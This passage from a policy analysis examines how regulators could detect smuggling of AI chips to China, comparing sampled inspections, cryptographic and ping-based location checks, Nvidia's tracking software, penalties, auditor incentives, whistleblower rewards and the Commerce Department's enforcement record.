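So far, a missing chip has left an empty space. A smuggler can fill the space with a substitute, so let q be the chance that a check exposes one. Each random pick now reveals a problem with probability fq, and

chance of finding at least one problem = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of checks needed for 95% confidence.

| Share of chips replaced | Every substitute exposed (q = 1) | Half exposed (q = 0.5) | One in ten exposed (q = 0.1) | None exposed (q = 0) |
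|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 | No number is enough |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No number is enough |

When a check cannot expose a replica (q = 0), the chance of finding one is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0, however many units are checked. This apparently happened in the Supermicro-linked case, in which auditors recorded 2,107 units in warehouses that the defendants had allegedly filled with replicas. If looking at a box and its label couldn't expose a replica, counting more boxes would not have helped. If the auditors had instead switched machines on, and this test caught nine replicas in ten, six checks would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one replica even if only half the units were fake.

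Even the columns for q = 0.5 and q = 0.1 are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each check were an independent chance to spot a replica. An inspector who doesn't know how to recognise a replica will miss all of them. If only half of inspection teams can recognise one, q averages 0.5, but no sample size will raise the chance of detection above 50%, so improving the tests would help more than checking more chips.

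The best available test of a chip's identity is cryptographic. The maker stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip an unpredictable random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A dummy chip has no key, so it can't produce a valid signature. Replaying an old signature fails because the inspector sends a new number each time. A serial number is weaker evidence, even if software reads it from the chip, because anyone who has seen it can copy it.

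A replica could still pass the check if it contained a small computer that forwards the inspector's number to the real chip in China and returns the signature. The inspector can defeat this by unplugging the network cable or by timing the answer.

### Does it matter if the company knows the date?

A company that knows when inspectors will visit can hide missing chips. Suppose it reports 1,000 chips at each of five sites but has sent all the chips from one site to China. If inspectors visit one site a week and announce the order, the company can truck chips between sites so that each is full when inspected. If inspectors visit all five sites at once, they will find the empty one. If they have enough people for only two sites but give no warning, they have a 40% chance of choosing the empty one.

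Cryptographic identity checks make it much harder to pass an inspection with chips borrowed from another site, because the borrowed chips would not be on the inspected site's list. Visiting sites simultaneously matters most when inspectors can count chips but not verify their identities.

Random timing is useful only because smugglers prepare for inspections. If a violation starts on a random date, an inspection held on the same date every year has a 50% chance of coming within six months. An inspection with a 1-in-12 chance of happening each month has only a 41% chance. The fixed schedule is therefore slightly faster against a smuggler who ignores it, but one who plans around it will send the chips away the day after an inspection and have a year to arrange replicas before the next.

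The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspection, and that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee either.

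The bill's word "periodic" can fairly be read to mean scheduled audits, but it doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could easily require them in its regulations. Audits are also only one of about four options in the bill, and the department decides which ones companies use. The wording matters more if inspectors only count boxes, because a smuggler with a week's notice can fill a warehouse with them. The alleged preparations at Company-1, with about 100 workers, would have been hard to arrange overnight. If each chip has to sign a random number, the smuggler has to bring the real chips back from China, which may take more than a week.

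Complete surprise is also difficult abroad, because US officials generally need the host government's cooperation and anyone who hears about a visit in advance could warn the company. An exporter or private auditor might get in faster if the sales contract gives them a right of entry.

### Measuring distance with a signal

Ping-based location verification uses the same signed answer, but the inspector stays at home. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it and replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways,

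greatest possible distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. This is why the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, considers pings harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* identifies delay-based schemes as the most promising way to verify location.

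Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables don't run in straight lines, and routers and the chip need time to process the message. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the bound. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise works, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Central Singapore and Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart, so a ping could not reliably show which side of the border a chip is on, let alone which building it is in.

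A rough location is often enough. CNAS proposed in 2025 that chip designers give owners a way to prove that a chip is not in China, which is easier than proving exactly where it is. But the landmark servers have to be close to the chips. Hanoi is about 2,200 kilometres from Singapore and only about 140 from the Chinese border, so response times measured from Singapore could not distinguish a chip in Hanoi from one just across the border. A server in Hanoi could rule out China if the chip replied in less than about 0.9 milliseconds.

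The method also depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every ping while the real chip ran in China. They propose instead to identify each chip by its hardware fingerprint, a set of physical characteristics that are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even as their temperatures and workloads change.

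### What does silence mean?

If nothing happens when a chip stops replying, a smuggler can keep it off the internet and doesn't need to steal a key. A missing reply is therefore the most important signal for a regulator to interpret, but chips that haven't been diverted also stop replying when they are in storage, under repair or in a data centre kept offline for security.

Suppose a regulator tracks 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are in China and never reply. If 5% of the other 99,000 also fail to reply in any given week, the regulator sees 5,950 unresponsive chips, and only 17% of them are in China. If it waits three months, and by then only 1% of the other chips have still not replied at all, the list shrinks to 1,990 chips, about half of which are in China. Waiting removes most of the false alarms, but three months is long enough for a front company to buy chips, ship them and disappear.

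Pings are particularly weak before installation. Avellar notes that they give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because nobody has switched the chips on. In the Supermicro-linked case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers and sent them on to China at this stage. A chip first switched on in China, on a private network, might never reply to a ping.

The regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and inspect chips that miss it. Owners of offline data centres could choose regular on-site inspections instead. Honest companies with delayed construction would face some inspections, but smugglers could no longer claim indefinitely that their chips were still in boxes.

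### Pings or inspectors?

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is the most thorough comparison of the methods so far. They judged five categories of method by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The table gives their verdicts, as Feldgoise described them to Tavenner.

| Category | Meets all four criteria? |
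|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | No |
| Video inspections | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation by satellite (GPS) or by the networks a chip connects to | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Yes |

All the methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

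Pings would usually be cheaper than inspections because, once the servers and software exist, each extra ping costs almost nothing, while each extra inspection requires a flight and a few days of an expert's time. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If a site inspection costs $20,000, which is only a guess, $1 million would pay for 50 visits. A country with ten times as many chips may need ten times as many visits, but it would need far fewer than ten times as many landmark servers.

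The IAPS estimate of a few hundred thousand dollars a year may be too low. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", but that sum would be small for a government. Part of the difference is probably that a system for enforcing the law needs secure servers, support for many chip models and staff to deal with chips that don't respond.

Inspections did not come out ahead in any of the 10 million scenarios, which is impressive but less conclusive than the number suggests, because the scenarios are different settings of one model rather than separate pieces of evidence. They show that the ranking holds across the ranges of costs and smuggling rates that CSET considered reasonable. But if smugglers learned to extract keys cheaply, pings might detect almost none of their chips, and inspections would come out ahead whatever they cost.

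Detected chips per dollar is also a narrow measure, because it counts a chip the same whether a ping or an inspection detects it. An inspector who finds an empty rack can question the staff and copy the delivery papers that afternoon, while a missing ping is a lead that still requires someone to visit the site. CSET recommends using inspections to follow up the leads from pings.

The researchers write that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention and reduce its net value. Pings can't show who is using a chip, so they don't help police remote access. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost of evading the checks could deter some smugglers, but nobody can know how many.

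CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose their own location-verification method, so that the industry can test several, and decide later whether to require pings or another method. It also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to verify its location, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

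Avellar reaches similar conclusions in a list of methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. On-site inspections work but take so much labour that Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone on site with a camera, are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. Pings could provide the first warning, and a video or on-site inspection could follow when something looks wrong. Video can therefore be useful alongside other methods, even though it fails CSET's security test on its own.

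The menu also includes two checks on the customer. An exporter can search corporate filings for hidden owners before it ships, and can compare the declared use of the chips with the customer's actual business. A real cloud company that diverts some of its chips could pass both checks.

Avellar says that BIS, the exporter or an accredited outside auditor could carry out any of these checks, though the United States has no accreditation system for such auditors yet. Using private companies seems unavoidable, since Avellar expects that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal 2027 would not fully solve the agency's shortage of resources.

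### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that does part of this job, an optional monitoring service for data centres that it announced in December 2025 and now calls Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to manage many chips, for example by tracking power use and finding hot spots and failing parts. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to a cloud service. The service also uses cryptography to verify the chips' integrity, as Nvidia explains to developers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the service combines these readings with communication delays to estimate where the chips are.

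On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says it will also continue its own visits to customers' sites.

This is a large change from an optional service, and it targets the right kind of company, the kind Megaspeed was. But the tool covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Most of those chips presumably belong to customers who volunteered, which smugglers don't do. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not announced a start date, which chip models it will include or what happens to a customer that refuses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* mentions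 a report that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, so losing that status may be one penalty for refusing.

Fleet Intelligence relies on a signed proof of identity that works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to Voltgrid News. That excludes the older H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI estimates made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

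A more basic weakness is that the operator decides which servers to enrol. According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, Fleet Intelligence shows the servers on which the customer has installed and enrolled the program. If a company buys 1,000 chips, sends 400 to China and enrols the other 600, Fleet Intelligence will show 600 healthy chips in the right country. To notice the missing 400, someone has to compare the enrolled chips with a list of everything the company bought. Nvidia may not have that list, because it sells many of its chips indirectly. IAPS recommended combining pings with a central chip registry, which would supply the list.

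### Is tracking feasible, and would customers accept it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that mandatory tracking may not work, calling the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalls that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

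Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of feasibility than either statement, because a company is unlikely to impose software on its own customers if it thinks the software can't work. But estimating the location of a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than catching someone who is trying to cheat, and Voltgrid News cites a warning that attackers with ample resources might fake an approved location.

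Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects instead that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location pings to police remote access. It is a much weaker argument against using them to detect physical diversion, because a chip that BIS has approved only for Singapore should not be in Shenzhen, whoever is using it.

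Customers may also fear that a chip that reports its location could secretly do other things. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that tracking and secret backdoors are the same problem for Nvidia, because either could make foreign buyers lose trust in the company. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, warned in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American supremacy in AI.

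The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the legislation would not create anything like the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. In a ping, the chip only signs a random number, which reveals nothing about the customer's data. The fund also says that the companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

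That should reassure customers, but it makes detection less likely. The companies would hold the data and decide which evidence was credible, much as drug distributors decided which orders were suspicious. CSET's independent operator would be a reasonable compromise, because it could tell BIS about every chip that failed to report or was out of place without disclosing the locations of the others.

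### What to check after the pings

In the earlier example, inspectors have two days to check 10,000 chips. Suppose a landmark server pings the site before they arrive, and 9,200 chips send valid replies while 800 don't respond. The inspectors don't know that 400 of the silent chips are in China and the other 400 are in a storeroom.

Across the whole site, 4% of the chips are missing, so a random sample would need 74 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Half of the silent chips are missing, so five checks among them are enough (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97), provided each is in a different server. The pings therefore reduce the number of checks by more than 90%. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise argues that location checks in general would help regulators direct their limited resources to suspicious activity.

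The inspectors should still test some of the 9,200 chips that replied. A company that had extracted the keys from its diverted chips would make sure its substitutes answered every ping, so they would all be in this group. If 5% of the group were substitutes, 59 checks would give the inspectors a 95% chance of catching the company. But asking for another signature would be useless, because a computer with a stolen key would pass that test as easily as the ping, and q would again be zero. The inspectors could instead unplug the server from the network and give it a large calculation that takes an H100 a minute and an ordinary computer hours.

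## What would give companies, auditors and regulators a reason to report honestly and act?

Inspectors who can identify a substitute chip can still take a bribe to sign a false report. Reporting also depends on sellers to raise suspicions, even when they may lose a large customer by doing so, and on officials to investigate those suspicions. All of them, like the smuggler, will weigh what they could lose by being honest against the risks of being dishonest.

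### What would deter a smuggler?

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a broker called Mike, who reportedly dealt in 4,800 chips. The servers cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and resold for about $230 million, a gain of $50 million before shipping costs and bribes. A smuggler who cares only about average profit will stay out of such a deal if

detection probability × penalty > gain.

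If the chance of detection is 25%, Epoch AI's median assumption, the penalty has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million, which is more than the servers cost. The table shows the same calculation for other detection rates in Epoch AI's range.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 10% | Over $500 million |
| 25% | Over $200 million |
| 60% | Over $83 million |
| 80% | Over $63 million |

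This assumes that smugglers keep the $50 million even if investigators catch them. If officials seize the servers before the sale, the smuggler instead loses the $180 million purchase price. With a 25% chance of seizure, the average result is 0.75 × $50 million − 0.25 × $180 million = −$7.5 million, so the deal loses money on average even without a fine.

But Epoch AI's 25% is a guess at the share of smuggling that is ever detected, and much of that is detected only after the sale. Suppose officials seize 5% of shipments in transit and discover another 20% after the sale, when they can recover only the $50 million profit. The smuggler then makes $28.5 million on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.05 × 180), and a fine would have to exceed $114 million to deter the deal.

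The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows penalties of this size. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so the maximum here is at least $360 million. But BIS may be unable to collect the penalty, because a front company can send its money abroad and close.

Prison is harder to avoid in this way, and the act allows up to 20 years for wilful violations. If ten organisers split the $50 million and each has a 25% chance of spending five years in prison, each accepts an average of 1.25 years in prison for $5 million. Anyone who values a year of freedom at more than $4 million should refuse. A warehouse manager who faces the same risk but gets only $100,000 for ignoring the scheme should refuse if he values a year of freedom at more than $80,000. The threat of prison may therefore deter helpers most, and a large scheme needs them. It is much less of a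 deterrent to organisers whom US police can't reach, such as Chang in the Supermicro-linked case, who is still at large.

### Why would a seller report a good customer?

Suppose a server maker would earn $18 million (10%) on a $180 million order and thinks there is a 20% chance that the customer is a smuggler. If investigators catch a quarter of smugglers, the chance that the order leads to a penalty is only 5%. A company that cares only about money will fill the order unless it expects that penalty to exceed $18 million ÷ 0.05 = $360 million. BIS could demand at most $360 million on an order of this value, and regulators rarely demand the maximum.

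The seller's legal risk also depends on what it knew. Many of the most serious export offences require knowledge, so a seller that asks probing questions and then ships anyway is worse off than one that never asked. The rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors may find such avoidance hard to prove.

Nvidia defends its record by pointing to what it believed about its buyers. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee says he did not think Nvidia had ever sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them on to China or planning to. That could be true even if several customers were smugglers. At the hearing on 3 December, Huang said that the end users of rented chips were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reports him saying that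 Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed affiliates it had learned about from recent news coverage. If Nvidia had had a strong financial reason to trace those affiliates, it might have found them before the reporters did.

Making the last recorded holder liable for missing chips would provide that reason, because the holder would have to pay whether or not it knew. Suppose the penalty is twice the value of the chips and a registry with inspections raises the chance of detection to 50%. The order above then carries an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.5 × $360 million = $36 million, twice the profit, so the seller should refuse the order or find out more.

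The seller should also refuse any other customer of this size that it thinks is more than 10% likely to be a smuggler, although nearly nine in ten customers just above that threshold would be honest. Drug distributors' order limits had a similar effect on pharmacies that treat addiction. Strict liability is therefore better when the seller can resolve its doubts, for example by paying for an inspection of the customer's site.

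A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it makes certain checks and reports its doubts, so the company risks much less by reporting. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. The protection should depend on what the seller actually did, since otherwise it could gain immunity by filing a one-line report and then ship the servers anyway.

A duty to stop the shipment would prevent that. If the seller has to wait two weeks while BIS reviews the customer, and its capital costs 10% a year, holding $180 million of servers costs about $0.7 million. That is small compared with the $18 million profit, provided the customer waits. The duty has to apply to every seller, or the customer can go to a competitor that doesn't report. It also needs a time limit, because an overworked agency could otherwise block an honest sale for months by not answering.

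Nvidia has made its own changes. Besides the new compliance officer, Huang's statement lists a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. These may help, but the company still earns money when a doubtful sale goes through. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) that the Supermicro-linked case shows a clear failure of self-policing. That is mostly fair, although Supermicro's compliance staff held shipments before senior colleagues allegedly intervened. Better protection for such staff might have done more than another layer of management.

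Access to future chips may be a better incentive for data centres than fines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments let AI developers accumulate the newest chips only if they submit to oversight. The same condition could apply to cloud companies abroad. A real cloud company needs new chips every year or two and would lose its business without them. This incentive wouldn't work on a front company set up for one large order, because it doesn't need future chips.

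### When fear of fines produces too many reports

If reporting is easy and failing to report is risky, sellers may report almost everything. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents the first formal model of this problem in banking, where firms must tell the authorities about transactions that might involve money laundering.

In Takáts's model, banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and government agencies use the reports to decide whom to investigate. Banks have little reason to report unless they are fined for failing to report money laundering. But an excessive fine makes them also report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes the reports less useful to the agencies.

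A simplified version for chips shows how this happens. Suppose a report costs a seller $5,000 in work and annoyance to the customer, and the seller pays a fine if it fails to report an order that turns out to be diverted. It will report whenever

probability of diversion × fine > $5,000.

Sellers receive 22,220 orders a year. Twenty each have a 50% chance of being diverted, 200 each have a 5% chance, 2,000 each have a 0.5% chance, and the other 20,000 each have a 0.01% chance. On average, 32 orders are diverted. BIS can investigate 100 reports and picks them at random because they all look alike.

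| Fine for silence | Sellers report orders with a risk above | Reports | Diverted orders among them | Diverted orders BIS finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $50,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $500,000 | 1% | 220 | 20 | 9 |
| $5 million | 0.1% | 2,220 | 30 | 1.4 |
| $500 million | 0.001% | 22,220 | 32 | 0.1 |

With the largest fine, BIS's files include every diverted order, but BIS finds almost none of them. The DEA had a similar problem with its 1.5 million electronic reports, which officials said rarely produced leads.

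Takáts suggests smaller fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $45,000 fee would raise the cost of reporting to $50,000, so sellers facing a $500,000 fine would report only orders with a risk above 10%. But it is odd to charge a company for helping the government, and small resellers might prefer to risk the fine rather than pay the fee.

The dilution also depends on the reports looking alike. If sellers had to give their reasons and estimate the risk, BIS could start with the 20 orders rated riskiest and find about ten diverted ones, however many weak reports it also received. Sellers might exaggerate or play down the risk, but BIS could compare each company's past estimates with what inspectors found.

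Evidence from Italy suggests that more enforcement doesn't always make reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, using data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority. Inspections led banks to report more, notably when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The study concerns inspections, so Takáts may still be right about fines. An inspector can see whether a bank properly examined a transaction it didn't report, but a fine for not reporting punishes the bank even if it was careful and made an honest mistake.

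### Auditors who work for the company they audit

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have their emissions audited every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

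Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than the cost of measuring the pollution, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

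The experiment covered all 473 factories that had to use private auditors in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly put half of the factories in each region under new rules. Each of these factories had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of the work and a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

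Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%, leaving about 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

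The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The Gujarat rules fixed a problem similar to one in the Supermicro-linked case, where Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and Company-1 allegedly entertained a compliance worker during the next audit. The table shows how the rules might apply to chips.

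| Rule in Gujarat | Version for chips | How a smuggler might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | BIS draws the auditor by lot from an accredited pool | Approach every auditor, if the country has only a few |
| Flat fee from a central fund | A charge on each chip sold pays for audits | Offer a bribe many times the fee |
| Unannounced back-checks | A second team retests some of the same chips | Get a warning from a local official |
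| Pay for accuracy | Bonuses for accurate audits, loss of accreditation for false ones | Threaten the auditor |

A small charge on each chip could pay for the visits. Charging $10 for each of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported would have raised $1.36 million, enough for 68 visits at $20,000 each, and added about 0.03% to the average price.

Bribery is a bigger problem than it was in Gujarat because much more money is at stake. In the $180 million deal, a smuggler could offer an auditor $1 million and still keep 98% of the profit. If a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing the false report, the auditor would lose money on average by accepting only if exposure cost them more than $5 million. Losing accreditation would cost few auditors that much, so the rules would also need prison sentences or far more back-checks. A 50% chance of exposure would lower the threshold to $2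 million. Sending two auditors from different firms would force the smuggler to bribe both and risk one of them reporting the offer.

Giving auditors less to falsify would be safer than relying on bonuses, which won't keep an auditor honest if they fear for their family. If chips respond to a random challenge with a cryptographic signature and the responses go straight to BIS, an auditor can't invent the result, so there is less reason to threaten one. Using foreign teams that leave the country after each visit would also help.

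The Gujarat results therefore probably apply well to the ordinary conflict of interest, where an auditor wants to keep a client, but poorly to an auditor facing criminals.

### Rewards for insiders

Smugglers can bribe one auditor more easily than a hundred warehouse workers. Suppose 100 people help to stage an inspection and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a reward for reporting raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells rises to about 87%. The true figures are probably lower, because workers from the same town or family may all keep quiet, but a reward still gives smugglers a reason to involve fewer people.

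*Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) draws on American experience to assess such rewards for insiders who bring particularly valuable information about banks' severe breaches of money laundering rules. Limiting rewards to serious cases would help avoid the flood of weak reports that Takáts describes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million.

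In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower reward programme at BIS. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive between $20 million and $60 million from a $200 million penalty, far more than a smuggler could offer each of 100 workers to stay silent. But if rewards come out of fines, a whistleblower would receive little when the fined company is a shell with few assets. A minimum payment from public money would fix that, at least for large seizures.

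If the reward grows with the size of the fine, an insider may wait for more shipments before reporting, so Congress could reduce the reward for people who delay. Many of the most likely informants work in Malaysia or Taiwan, where US law gives them little protection against being sacked or worse. They would need a way to report anonymously and still claim the reward.

### Does BIS have the means and the motive?

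A smuggler's chance of punishment depends on whether BIS acts on what it finds. If investigators notice 25% of smuggling but half of those cases end without a penalty, the chance falls to 12.5%, and the penalty needed to deter the $180 million deal doubles to $400 million.

BIS's budget, which CNAS estimated at $191 million in 2025, has to cover every kind of controlled export, including aircraft parts and machine tools. The request for fiscal 2027 is $450 million. In 2025 BIS reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. At two end-use checks a week, that officer could make about 100 a year, and not all of them would be for AI chips. FDD wants Congress to give BIS more resources and to improve its cooperation with the FBI.

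More money wouldn't necessarily change how officials handle difficult cases. An official who investigates a major company risks a fight with its lawyers and perhaps the White House, while few people will notice if the official doesn't pursue a lead. The DEA's record suggests that these incentives matter, since the agency let the owner of Sav-Rite keep trading for two years after a raid.

Outsiders have few ways to make BIS act. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the agency's work from ordinary court review, so a rival company would struggle to sue it for ignoring a report. GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can audit it, but their audits often appear years after the events. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and cut budgets, but it tends to do so after a scandal becomes public.

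A law could require BIS to respond to any report of, say, 1,000 or more missing chips within 30 days, either by opening an investigation or by recording why it didn't. The law could also require that copies go to the FBI and the inspector general, so that no single office could suppress them. BIS could publish how many reports it received and how many led to a site visit. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS's November 2026 rule doesn't specify how the government will measure enforcement success.

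### The controversy over Nvidia and the Commerce Department

In November 2026, the question of whether BIS acts on its evidence became a national scandal. *The New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife and resigned on 12 November. He soon returned to the job and testified to the Senate as chief executive on 3 December.

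The allegations about the Commerce Department matter more for reporting than the affair, which has had most of the attention. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* relies on department insiders. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes CBS's report that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. Investigators reportedly grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

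Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from official statements and press reports, helps separate what officials have confirmed from what unnamed sources say. The table draws on this timeline and the other accounts.

| Subject | On the record | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Huang told senators he believes that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China | Whether Nvidia ignored warning signs; it says it obeyed the export rules |
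| Alice Huang | Jensen Huang says he gave her no confidential information and did not think she was a spy | US intelligence reportedly suspects her; AP could not confirm the reports of the affair |
| Megaspeed investigation | Commerce began it in 2024; Justice took the lead after the June 2025 site check; neither has announced charges | Unnamed sources say Commerce paused its work at Justice's request |
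| Nvidia's contact with investigators | Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" | An unnamed official says Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025, citing permission from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, and that the staff declined to meet |
| Other chip cases | The government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations | Insiders say dozens of other cases stalled |

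AP's caution appears in its article *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), published the day Huang stepped down. The official account of Megaspeed comes from a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice. They credit the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick, although the investigation began in 2024 and he took office in February 2025. They also say that Commerce's penalties across all export cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

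The charges against 17 defendants don't disprove the allegation that other cases stalled. An agency can bring six good cases and drop dozens of others, and nobody can tell whether six is a lot without knowing how many it opened. But the decisions that CBS's sources objected to may have been reasonable. Some leads are weak, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back to avoid alerting a suspect. Such a request could explain why Commerce reportedly paused its work on Megaspeed.

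BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not put it on the Entity List until 17 months later, after the story had become public. In between, the company reportedly imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips. Singapore's government asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". On 16 November, President Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it", apparently meaning the Megaspeed case.

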